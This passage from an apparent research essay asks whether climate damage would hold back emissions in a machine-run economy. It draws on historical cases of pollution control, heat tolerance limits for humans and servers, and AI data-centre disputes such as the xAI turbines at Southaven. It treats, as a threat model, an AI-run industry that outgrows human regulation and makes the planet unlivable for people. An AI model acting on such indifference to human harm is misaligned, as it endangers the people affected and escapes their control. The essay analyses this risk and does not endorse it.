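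Another prominent estimate has been retracted. In April 2024 *Nature* published a paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which projected a 19% loss of world income by mid-century. They retracted it in December 2025 after two critiques and planned to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Faulty economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 had strongly influenced the result, and the analysis had understated its statistical uncertainty. The revised loss is 17%, according to Associated Press' *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025). By then the central banks' climate network had only just updated its scenarios based on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Neither Woodard and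 colleagues' result nor Bilal and Känzig's depends on the retracted paper.

### Slower warming at the cost of output

Bilal and Känzig take the path of temperature as given, so the damage in their projection does not reduce emissions. A rough calculation can add that step. Suppose that emissions fall in proportion to output, and that warming rises in proportion to total emissions. Let W be the further warming that would occur without any feedback, T the further warming that actually occurs, and d the share of output lost per degree. After T degrees, the economy is only 1 − dT times as large as it would have been, so it adds warming at only that fraction of the original rate. Adding up the steps gives

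T = (1 − e^(−dW)) / d

If warming without the feedback (W) is 2°C and the loss of output per degree (d) is 26%, which is Bilal and Känzig's 53% loss spread over two degrees, the planet warms by about 1.56°C, so the feedback prevents 0.44°C of warming. Less warming also means less damage, which weakens the feedback, and output ends up 41% lower instead of 53%. With a loss of 3% per degree, the feedback prevents only 0.06°C, and with 1% per degree, about 0.02°C.

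Even the largest of these effects only slows the warming, because a smaller economy still adds carbon dioxide to the air. In the formula, warming stops only when dT reaches 1. At 26% per degree, that happens after 3.8°C of further warming, when output is zero. The formula shouldn't be taken literally that far, but it shows why this feedback cannot protect people from catastrophe. Unless something else replaces fossil fuels, emissions reach zero only when the whole economy has gone. In Woodard and colleagues' most extreme case, warming destroys 61% of world output by 2100, but total fossil emissions fall by only about a third, partly because the economy burns much of the fuel before the damage becomes severe.

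The historical record also suggests that climate damage reduces emissions only weakly. Bilal and Känzig calculate that world output per head would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. An economy a fifth larger, with the same technology, would emit about a fifth more. So on their figures, warming has been holding emissions down for decades, but emissions have risen anyway. They add that short-run falls in emissions hardly change the temperature, so a country recovering from a bad year gets almost no relief from warming by having polluted less that year.

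Any benefit comes from people losing work, crops, homes and sometimes their lives. Woodard and colleagues write that the economic feedback offsets the natural one "only through damages to the global economy". The damage may also hinder better remedies, because a country that has lost a fifth of its income has less to spend on sea walls and on replacing coal power stations.

### Hours of work lost to heat

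The clearest direct evidence of harm to workers comes from the Lancet Countdown, an international group of researchers who track the effects of climate change on health. Its *Data Explorer* (2026) estimates that the world lost 573 billion potential hours of work to heat in 2025. This is an estimate of how much work people could not do safely in the heat, not a count of actual absences. The total was the second highest on record and 35% above the yearly average for 2006–15. The record is 639 billion hours in 2024, according to *Climate change inaction costs millions of lives each year*, a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

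The hours lost in 2024 average nearly 180 for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or more than four working weeks. Four weeks is about 8% of a year, but the lost income was $1.09 trillion, almost 1% of world output, so the lost hours must have been mostly in poorly paid work. A farm labourer who stops at noon loses a large part of a small income, but world output falls only slightly. If emissions follow output, they also fall only slightly.

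Climate change did not cause all of the lost hours, since people in hot countries rested in the afternoon long before the planet began to warm. Warming therefore reduces output by less than 1% today through lost working hours, though this effect is growing.

### The loop without human workers

An AI-run economy would lose the part of this feedback that acts through workers and customers, but other damage would remain. Storms would still bring down transmission lines, floods would close ports, and droughts could deprive power stations of cooling water. Keen and colleagues' objection to treating indoor work as safe also applies to machines, because a robot factory stops when its electricity or parts don't arrive. Heat would also still make power stations and grids less efficient, which raises emissions.

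No study cited here divides total climate damage between people and equipment, so the table shows results for several possible splits. The results use the formula above and again assume 2°C of further warming without feedback.

| Share of the damage that acts through people | Warming prevented in an AI-run economy, if total damage is 26% of output per degree | Warming prevented, if total damage is 3% per degree |
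|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44°C | 0.06°C |
| A quarter | 0.34°C | 0.04°C |
| Half | 0.24°C | 0.03°C |
| Three quarters | 0.12°C | 0.01°C |
| All | 0 | 0 |

If half of the damage acts through people, an AI-run economy loses a little under half of the feedback. That makes the planet 0.2°C warmer on the high damage estimate and makes no measurable difference on the low one. Woodard and colleagues' results suggest that the feedback could also reach zero while some damage remains. If three quarters of their 22% loss disappeared, the remaining loss would be about 5.5%, close to the bottom of their range, where the economic feedback no longer reduces carbon dioxide.

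The figures for lost hours help show which row is realistic. If Bilal and Känzig are right that output would be more than 20% higher without warming, then warming has already lowered output by at least 17%. Lost working hours, at almost 1%, would make up no more than about 6% of that loss. If each degree instead lowers output by 3%, the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far has lowered it by about 4%, and lost hours could account for up to a quarter of the loss. Both shares leave out some of the harm to people, such as illness, slower work and lower spending. They also leave out crop failures, which should be counted because an economy of machines would not need the food. The true share is therefore higher, possibly much higher, but this evidence gives no reason to think that most of the present feedback depends on human bodies.

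At higher temperatures the share would rise. A human economy in which most people were too hot to work would produce very little, and one in which they had died would produce nothing. Machines that tolerated the same heat could keep producing, though with damaged equipment. At moderate warming, automation therefore removes only a weak limit on emissions. It makes a large difference only when conditions are close to killing people in great numbers, and by then the fall in a human economy's emissions would come too late for many of them.

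Faster growth could matter more than the missing workers. A 53% loss of output sets back an economy growing at 1.75% a year by more than forty years. At 30% a year, the highest rate that Growiec and Prettner suggest for full automation, the same loss sets it back by about three years. Even if climate damage hit machines as hard as people, the faster-growing economy would be burning as much fuel as before after about three years, unless it had stopped using fossil fuels for some other reason.

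## When people harmed by pollution have made it stop

Climate damage on its own reduces emissions too little and too late to protect people, so a strong restraint has to be deliberate. People have chosen to pollute less many times, and those cases give some idea of why. The cases also suggest what would be missing if machines, or people who lived far from the harm, made the decisions.

### Sewage and smoke in London

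In the 1850s London's sewers emptied into the Thames, which flows past the Houses of Parliament. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. By 1856 Joseph Bazalgette, the chief engineer of the city's new Board of Works, had designed large sewers to catch the waste before it reached the river and carry it east of the city. The Board and the government then spent two years arguing over where the sewers should end and who should pay for them.

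In the hot summer of 1858, the smell from the river, known as the Great Stink, became unbearable inside Parliament. Staff hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime, and members talked of moving. Like most doctors of the time, members thought foul air spread disease, so they believed the smell could kill them. Benjamin Disraeli, the finance minister, introduced a bill on 15 July, and it became law on 2 August. The Board could now borrow £3 million, a little over £1 for each Londoner, and repay it from a local tax over forty years.

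A few weeks of discomfort for members of Parliament settled the argument over the sewers, after some 25,000 cholera deaths, mostly among poorer people, had failed to. Their theory of disease was wrong, since cholera spreads mainly through water, but the sewers worked. London's last epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people, most of them in a part of the East End that the new system did not yet serve. The sewers released untreated waste into the river downstream of the city, and London began to treat it only in the late 1880s.

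A worse disaster nearly a century later moved the government less. For five days in December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. Officials put the deaths at about 4,000. In 2001, Michelle Bell and Devra Davis estimated 12,000, because they also counted the excess deaths over the next two months. Ministers breathed the same air, but most of the dead were old, very young or already ill. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, privately suggested appointing a committee so that the government would at least look busy.

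The committee turned out to be useful. Its 1954 report put the cost of dirty air to the country at £250 million a year, and Gerald Nabarro, a backbench member of Parliament, pressed the government by introducing his own bill. The Clean Air Act of July 1956 let councils ban household smoke in chosen areas, where public money covered 70% of the cost of converting a fireplace. Families could switch to gas, electricity or smokeless coal, and many were already doing so for convenience. Smoke had begun to decline before the Act, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement the law caused.

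The Act did little about sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas that also comes from burning coal. Britain's new power stations had tall chimneys that kept the gas out of nearby streets, and the wind carried some of it to Norway and Sweden, where it fell as acid rain and killed fish. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén drew attention to the problem in 1967. Britain's electricity board disputed the evidence for years, and Britain accepted large cuts only in 1988, under a European directive.

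The British government took three and a half years to act on coal pollution that killed its own voters, but about twenty when the victims were fish in other countries. Distance probably explains some of the difference, because the Norwegians had no vote in Britain. It can't explain all of it, since dead fish are a much smaller harm than dead people and removing sulphur from a power station's exhaust is expensive.

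### The ozone layer

People have also acted on harm that was global, invisible and mostly still to come. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The skin cancers this caused would appear decades later.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later turned the cut into a ban. Every country joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances covered. A 2022 UN assessment projected that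 ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The low price of substitutes was a major reason the United States supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites US government estimates that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion, more than sixty times the cost. It therefore had much less reason to wait for other countries to act than it does with carbon dioxide. Sunstein cites estimates that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, and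 the country never ratified it.

The CFC industry was also small. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, earned only a few percent of its revenue from CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements, whereas no oil company is in that position with oil.

Sunstein's comparison relies on an early, low estimate of climate damage. If Bilal and Känzig's much higher estimate is right, the United States would now gain from deep cuts in carbon dioxide even if it acted alone, as was true of CFCs. Instead, it has left the Paris Agreement. Perhaps the estimate is too high, or politicians don't believe it. A national gain also may not be enough when the losers are large industries that can lobby and the people who benefit hardly notice the harm they avoid.

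### China's soot and its carbon dioxide

In January 2013 a monitor at the US embassy in Beijing recorded almost 900 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. These particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The World Health Organization's guideline for a single day was then 25 micrograms. That September the Chinese government published a plan to clean the air by 2017. Its steepest target was a 25% cut in fine particles in the region around the capital. Planners expected the whole programme to need about 1.7 trillion yuan ($280 billion) of investment.

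Power stations and steelworks fitted filters, and officials closed old factories and replaced coal stoves with gas. Beijing's yearly average fell from about 90 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air in 2013 to about 30 in 2024. Public anger worried the leaders, who lived in Beijing themselves, though voters couldn't have forced the change because China has no competitive national elections. The leaders were less exposed to the hardship the cleanup caused. In the winter of 2017, officials in neighbouring Hebei province removed coal stoves before the gas had arrived, leaving some homes and schools without heating.

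Over the same years China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a fifth, much of it from the same chimneys. A power station can filter out its soot and keep running, but the filter doesn't catch carbon dioxide, the main product of burning coal. Cutting carbon dioxide means burning less coal or installing expensive equipment to capture it. Emissions have nearly stopped growing since 2024, mainly because solar and wind farms now meet much of the growth in demand for electricity.

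Cleaner air has added slightly to global warming, because sulphate particles reflect sunlight. Bjørn Samset and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the large cut in these particles over East Asia had warmed the planet by about 0.07°C.

China is the most informative of these cases because soot and carbon dioxide came from the same fuel, in the same country, under the same leaders. The government cut soot, which people in the capital could see, by two thirds, but let carbon dioxide emissions grow for another decade. The price of soot filters explains part of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much, because people were also breathing the soot.

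### Whether rich countries clean up

A rich country can more easily afford filters and sewers, and its citizens may insist on them. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger provided the first well-known evidence for this in 1991, in a paper on the environmental effects of a North American free trade agreement. They compared cities in several dozen countries and found that sulphur dioxide and smoke rose with income up to about $4,000–5,000 a head, in 1985 dollars, and then fell. In 1995 they reported that most of the air and water pollutants they studied followed the same pattern, usually peaking before income reached $8,000 a head. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

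Researchers often test for the curve by fitting an equation of this kind to data from many countries:

ln p = a + b ln y − c (ln y)²

Here p is pollution per person and y is income per person. If b and c are both positive, pollution rises at first and then falls, and the peak comes at an income of

y = e^(b/2c)

A small change in c moves the peak a long way. If b is 1 and c is 0.05, the peak comes at an average income of about $22,000 a head. Lowering c to 0.04 moves it to about $268,000, far beyond the average income of any country. Carbon dioxide is a real example. In 1995 Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden put its peak at about $35,000 a head with one version of their equation and above $8 million with another, an income so high that the peak would in effect never come.

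Even the result for sulphur dioxide is fragile. In 2002, William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson added ten years of data, corrected some of the old figures, and found that the peak moved or disappeared with small changes to the method. David Stern reviewed 25 years of research in 2017 and concluded that economic growth tends to increase pollution at every level of income, while better technology and policy reduce it over time. In rich countries that grow slowly, the reductions can outweigh the increase. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that few countries had cut greenhouse gas emissions outright while their economies grew, and that these cuts were much too slow to meet the Paris targets.

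Kenneth Arrow and colleagues had explained in 1995 that the curve fits pollutants that do local, short-term harm, such as soot, sulphur and sewage, but not wastes that accumulate or pollutants such as carbon dioxide, whose harm is spread over the world and the distant future. They also warned that a country can reduce its own pollution by importing goods that are dirty to produce.

Grossman and Krueger thought higher income reduces pollution mainly through politics, because richer citizens demand stricter rules. Mariano Torras and James Boyce tested this in 1998 by examining literacy, political rights and inequality alongside income. Greater literacy and stronger rights tended to go with cleaner air and water, especially in poorer countries, and income explained less once these measures were included. An AI-run economy could multiply its output while the people who wanted clean air lost their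 rights and their share of the income, and the curve relating income to pollution gives no reason to expect pollution to fall in that case.

### AI data centres and their neighbours

The AI industry is a current test of whether people harmed by pollution can make it stop. People still own the data centres and buy most of their services, but the executives and customers seldom live next to these sites.

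Emissions are rising fast at Google and Amazon, two of the companies building AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon* reports that Google emitted 18.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, up more than 18% from 2024 and 82% from 2019. Google had promised to halve its emissions by 2030. Amazon, which aims to be carbon neutral by 2040, emitted 80.85 million tonnes, up 16% in a year and 58% since 2019. Both companies' emissions grew faster than their sales.

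Microsoft's emissions rose 25%, from 16 to 20 million tonnes (Roush 2026, *Desarrollo de IA por parte de Microsoft provocó aumento de 25%*). Endicott (2026), in *What Microsoft's raw sustainability numbers tell us*, attributes part of that increase to Microsoft's decision to stop buying some of the energy credits that had lowered its reported total, so its actual pollution grew by less than 25%. The three companies' totals add up to about 120 million tonnes, or 0.2% of the world's emissions. Amazon's total includes its warehouses and deliveries, so the share due to AI is smaller.

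These companies set their own climate targets, a form of deliberate feedback by owners and managers, but the targets are weakening as the companies race to build. Microsoft pledged to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but its AI push has wrecked that goal, according to *Microsoft's AI drive saw its carbon emissions grow by 25 percent* (Moon, 2026). *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering its own target. Google's head of sustainability says that the company's AI construction is outpacing the clean-up of the electricity grid. Google's electricity use rose by 39% in one year, from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours, according to figures in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026).

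Some data centre builders burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has done this around Memphis, Tennessee. Its Colossus 2 data centre gets power from a plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI under the US Clean Air Act, alleging that the company installed turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without air permits, and that there were at least 27 by April. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports the NAACP's estimate that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A Tom's Hardware headline, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, gives a much higher alleged figure of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons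 of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

Lawyers for the NAACP say xAI ran at least 35 turbines without permits at the Colossus site, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. It classed them as mobile because each sat on a trailer, and as temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The federal government also sided with xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The court refused on 19 October. By 24 October the department had also filed a claim against the NAACP (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). According to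 Bot Mutiny, the department's argument rests on national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's model.

On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources and let the case go ahead. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. If it did, the penalty could reach $124,426 a day for each violation, and the court could order pollution controls. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, calls such suits a last resort for communities when regulators fail to hold polluters accountable. If the allegations are true, both the state regulator and the federal government had failed the neighbours.

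Local governments have been much quicker to respond. US communities adopted more than 300 bans or pauses on data centres between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to stop construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In July, New York became the first state to pause new data centres. The state wanted to write rules that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. The pause lasts a year and covers centres of 50 megawatts or more (Hale 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*).

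The November elections strengthened the movement. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November, according to Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Boise, Idaho, then temporarily banned very large data centres because of the harm it expected, although nobody had applied to build one there. In Memphis, where residents already live near the turbines, the city council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. Residents complain about noise, electricity bills, water and fumes, which are all local harms, and carbon dioxide is a minor part of the dispute.

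*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that opponents stopped 16 data center projects between July and September 2026, compared with seven in the same months of 2025. The 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. Local governments refused seven of them and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

All this has hardly slowed the industry so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects one by one in October. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports its finding that the local pauses would probably delay 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they cover, while the firm expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. Most of the pauses missed the site, did not apply to the permit a project needed, or would expire before the project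 needed it. (SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry, but it has little reason to understate delays that its customers would want to know about.)

A large state can do more than a town. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the data center capacity due in the United States in 2028, and Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, considered a long freeze on permits there the biggest risk to the build-out. Governor Greg Abbott had paused environmental permits on 21 September, before the election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). By 18 November, fifteen days after the vote, regulators were reviewing permits again (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas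 regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

More pauses may follow in 2027, when newly elected governors could halt 41% of the country's planned data centres, according to Thomas's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (2026), though Thomas does not think the boom is over. Barkin and colleagues found that nine of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important states wanted to pause construction, and the other 11 wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades. Support for a pause was split about evenly between the parties. Conditions raise the price of a data centre without stopping it, and would reduce pollution only if they addressed it.

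Research has not kept up with these harms. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, most of them published before 2025. Only 1% of the studies on well-being looked at the social effects of the computing itself, such as the burden on communities near data centers. Of the environmental studies, 82% were positive about AI, largely because so many examined a single helpful application. Only 11% considered wider effects, such as the rebound effect. People in Southaven have therefore had to learn about their air mostly from what they could smell and from their lawyers.

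### What speeded the response

The table compares how long governments took to act after the public became alarmed. The starting dates are a matter of judgement, and people had known about most of these problems for much longer.

| Pollution | Were the deciders exposed? | Time from alarm to binding action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames sewage, 1858 | Yes | About two months | New sewers, already designed |
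| London smoke, 1952 | Yes, though mostly the weak died | Three and a half years | Other fuels, with subsidies |
| British acid rain in Scandinavia, 1967 | No | About 20 years | Costly equipment at power stations |
| CFCs, 1974 | Only to future harm | 13 years for a treaty, four for a US ban on most sprays | Cheap substitutes |
| Fine particles in China, 2013 | Yes | Eight months | Filters, gas and factory closures |
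| Turbines at Southaven, 2025 | Local residents, but not the federal government | None after more than a year | Permits and pollution controls |

Harm tends to bring faster action when it is local, visible and felt by those in power, but six cases can't establish a rule, and four of them are famous because they ended well. In Delhi, officials' own exposure to pollution hasn't been enough to stop it. The city's air contained around 100 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre in 2024, more than Beijing's in 2013, even though India's Parliament, ministries and Supreme Court are all there. Much of the smoke comes from farms and factories in neighbouring states, whose governments answer to other voters.

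The cost of stopping pollution matters at least as much as people's exposure to it. CFCs caused no smell or visible haze, but governments dealt with them faster than Britain dealt with acid rain because the substitutes were cheap and the expected harm to their own citizens was large. For most of the history of carbon dioxide emissions, substitutes for fossil fuels have not been cheap, and governments have not expected large harm to their own citizens, because the harm is spread across the world and the worst of it comes slowly.

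Some of the remedies also moved the pollution to people with less influence. London's sewage went downstream and Britain's sulphur went to Norway. A data centre that one county rejects can be built in the next, so hundreds of local bans may change where the industry pollutes more than how much. Moving the harm is possible only while there is somewhere else to send it. Carbon dioxide already spreads everywhere, and a loss of habitability across the whole planet would leave nowhere unaffected.

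### Deciders who do not breathe the air

An AI that ran a power company could know that its pollution was harming people anywhere on Earth without being harmed itself, just as Britain's electricity board was unharmed when its pollution harmed fish in Norway. The Justice Department is in a similar position with Southaven. Its lawyers in Washington don't breathe the air there, and they weigh the residents' health against a military use of AI that seems more important to them.

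The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a decision-maker unharmed by pollution could still act well. Its negotiators relied on chemistry, satellite readings and forecasts of cancer rather than on harm they had felt themselves. An AI system with the same goals and data could do likewise, perhaps within days. But a decision-maker that relies only on instruments is easier to fool. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to make the readings look better, but residents still breathed the same polluted air. In 1858 members of Parliament had the wrong theory and a stalled plan, and the smell still got them to act. An AI system with bad data or a badly specified goal would have no physical discomfort to warn it that something was wrong.

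People harmed by pollution would still notice it in an economy run by AI. Britain's Parliament could pass the Clean Air Act because it had power over the chimneys, and Southaven's residents can sue because US law lets people harmed by pollution take the polluter to court. A court order would stop a turbine whether a person or a machine runs it, provided that someone could enforce the order.

Even people who kept that power might be too slow to use it. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, which was quick for a global agreement. An economy growing at 1.75% a year becomes about 25% larger in that time. At Growiec and Prettner's 30% a year, it becomes about 30 times as large. Pollution would grow as much during the negotiations unless the economy came to pollute much less per unit of output.

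## What machines need from the planet, and how far they could change it

An AI-run economy that grew too fast for people to regulate might still break down before it made the planet unlivable for them. Data centres can overheat, and chip factories cannot work without water. But this would protect people only if machines were more fragile than they are, and Critch and Krueger assume the reverse in their Human Fragility Argument.

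### Heat

People shed heat mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Researchers therefore measure dangerous heat by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and keeps its skin at about 35°C. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, reasoned that if the wet-bulb temperature stays above 35°C, the body cannot shed this heat and warms until it dies. Their limit is generous because it assumes a person who is naked, soaked, out of the sun, in gale-force wind and doing no work.

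In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, peak wet-bulb temperatures rise by about 0.75°C for each degree of global warming. The first places would cross 35°C at about 7°C of warming above the early 2000s, and the places where most people now live would cross it at 11–12°C. Halstead estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would most likely cause 7°C of warming, but he measures from pre-industrial times, so his figure is almost a degree lower on Sherwood and Huber's scale.

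Most later work has lowered the limit. The physiologist Larry Kenney puts it closer to 31°C for healthy young adults, and lower for older ones, according to the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, published in 2023, calculates limits of 25.8–34.1°C for the young and 21.9–33.7°C for the old. The 35°C rule understates the danger most in hot, dry air, where people can't sweat fast enough. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, doubts that any single number is enough, because survival also depends on shade, wind, exertion and drinking water.

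Researchers in Ottawa tested the limit by keeping 12 volunteers at 42°C and 57% humidity for up to nine hours. Rizk reports in *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* that the volunteers' body temperatures kept climbing and many couldn't finish. Popular Science's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* says the study confirmed a wet-bulb threshold of 26–31°C. But the test conditions had a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C, so the nine-hour exposure alone doesn't show that 31°C is too hot.

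Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits* that the usual test sets the limit too low. Experimenters raise the humidity every few minutes until the volunteer's temperature turns upward, which doesn't give the body enough time to settle between steps. When the researchers let young adults adjust for four hours and then raised the humidity only once an hour, the measured limit was about 3.5°C higher and matched what people could stand in long exposures. If they are right, Sherwood and Huber's figure is close to correct for healthy young people, but still too high for many others.

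In most places the wet-bulb temperature now peaks at 26–27°C in a typical year. If that peak rises 0.75°C for each degree of warming, as Sherwood and Huber estimate, it would reach 31°C after about 6°C of warming and 35°C after 11–12°C.

Servers can tolerate more heat than people, although the air temperatures recommended for them are similar to those office workers find comfortable. At 50% humidity, someone sitting in trousers and a long-sleeved shirt starts to feel too warm above about 26°C, according to *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025). ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines most data centres follow, recommends supplying servers with air at 18–27°C, but allows 35°C for many servers and 45°C for the hardiest class. Nvidia has designed its newest AI systems to accept cooling water at 45°C, a temperature that would kill a person who stayed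 in a bath that hot. Water that warm can still cool the chips because they run much hotter. Humidity hardly affects such a system, because its coolers can pass heat to the outside air without evaporating anything.

If the outside air is too hot to cool the water, a refrigeration plant can pump the heat out, though this uses more electricity. To move heat from 45°C water to a radiator at 65°C, the theoretical minimum is 20/318, or about 6%, of the heat moved, and real equipment needs several times as much. Solar panels lose roughly 0.35% of their output for each degree of warming, so 12°C of warming, enough to make most people's homes deadly at times, would reduce a solar farm's output by about 4%.

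Machines do fail in milder weather than this if they aren't designed for it. On 19 July 2022, when London passed 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at data centres run by Google and Oracle. Their owners could fit larger coolers afterwards. People can't modify their bodies to withstand more heat, but they can air-condition the rooms they live in. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning would save most of humanity, because billions couldn't afford it, it wouldn't protect farm workers or most livestock, and every power cut would be an emergency.

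### Water, clean air and food

Chip factories need far cleaner water and air than people do. A large one can use nearly 40 million litres of ultrapure water a day, enough to meet the basic needs of about 760,000 people at 50 litres each. The air in its cleanest rooms can contain only about one ten-thousandth as much dust as ordinary indoor air. But the factory creates these conditions with filters, pumps and sealed rooms, so it can start with dirty water and smoky air that would make people ill.

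It could even start with seawater. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so desalinating all of a large factory's water would take 5 to 6 megawatts, a small addition to the 100 megawatts or more that such a factory already draws. Desalination could also give people enough to drink, but growing food with desalinated water would be expensive. A kilogram of wheat takes about a cubic metre of water. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to desalinate that much would cost 35 cents, more than the wheat usually sells for.

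Farms and chip factories have already competed for water. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers, while the chip industry brought in extra water by lorry and kept producing. Taiwan could import food, so nobody starved. The choice also made economic sense, because a cubic metre of water generates far more revenue in a chip factory than in a rice field. If fresh water were scarce everywhere, companies responding to the same prices would keep producing and leave farms dry.

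Unlike people, machines don't need food at all. Eight billion people consume about 0.9 terawatts (trillion watts) of food energy, less than a twentieth of the energy the world economy uses. Producing that food takes roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland, nearly all of it exposed to the weather, as well as pasture. People could in principle use much less land by growing food indoors or making protein with bacteria fed on hydrogen, but they would have to build the facilities on a vast scale before harvests failed.

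### Breakdowns and the human-run supply chain

A storm can stop a factory without destroying it. Floods in Thailand in 2011 cut world shipments of hard drives by more than a quarter within three months. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene halted the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply much of the very pure quartz used to make silicon for chips. People repaired the damage in both cases. The mines began to reopen within weeks, and hard-drive output largely recovered within about a year.

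Blair Fix, a researcher who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that machines are helpless without such repairs. People design an AI's hardware, supply its power and replace its broken parts, and he wrote that if they stopped, its intelligence would last a few seconds at best. Billions of years of evolution perfected living things' ability to feed, repair and copy themselves, and Fix thinks machines could match that ability only by evolving too. He concludes that until AI has a self-sustaining body, it poses exactly zero existential risk.

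If he is right, AI-run industry would stop while conditions were still well within the range humans can survive. Damage that killed the electricians would shut down the data centres, so the automatic feedback would still work, but only after the electricians had died.

His description still fits most industry in 2026. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that today's AI systems can't do everything people do, and says he has failed to automate his own job. (AGI is AI that could do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) But machines are gaining the kinds of skills Fix said they lacked. He gave driving as an example of a humble skill that machines struggle to copy, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. According to Binder, robots with ordinary cameras and simple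 grippers can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500.

Factories that copy their own machines have also existed for longer than Fix allows. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has had robots assembling other robots since 2001, without lights, heating or people on the floor. Engineers designed the process, so it did not require evolution. But people still work in the mines, smelters and chip factories that the plant depends on, and the most advanced chip-making machines contain about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Fix is right that today's AI would not outlive humanity, but he is wrong to treat the present supply chain as permanent.

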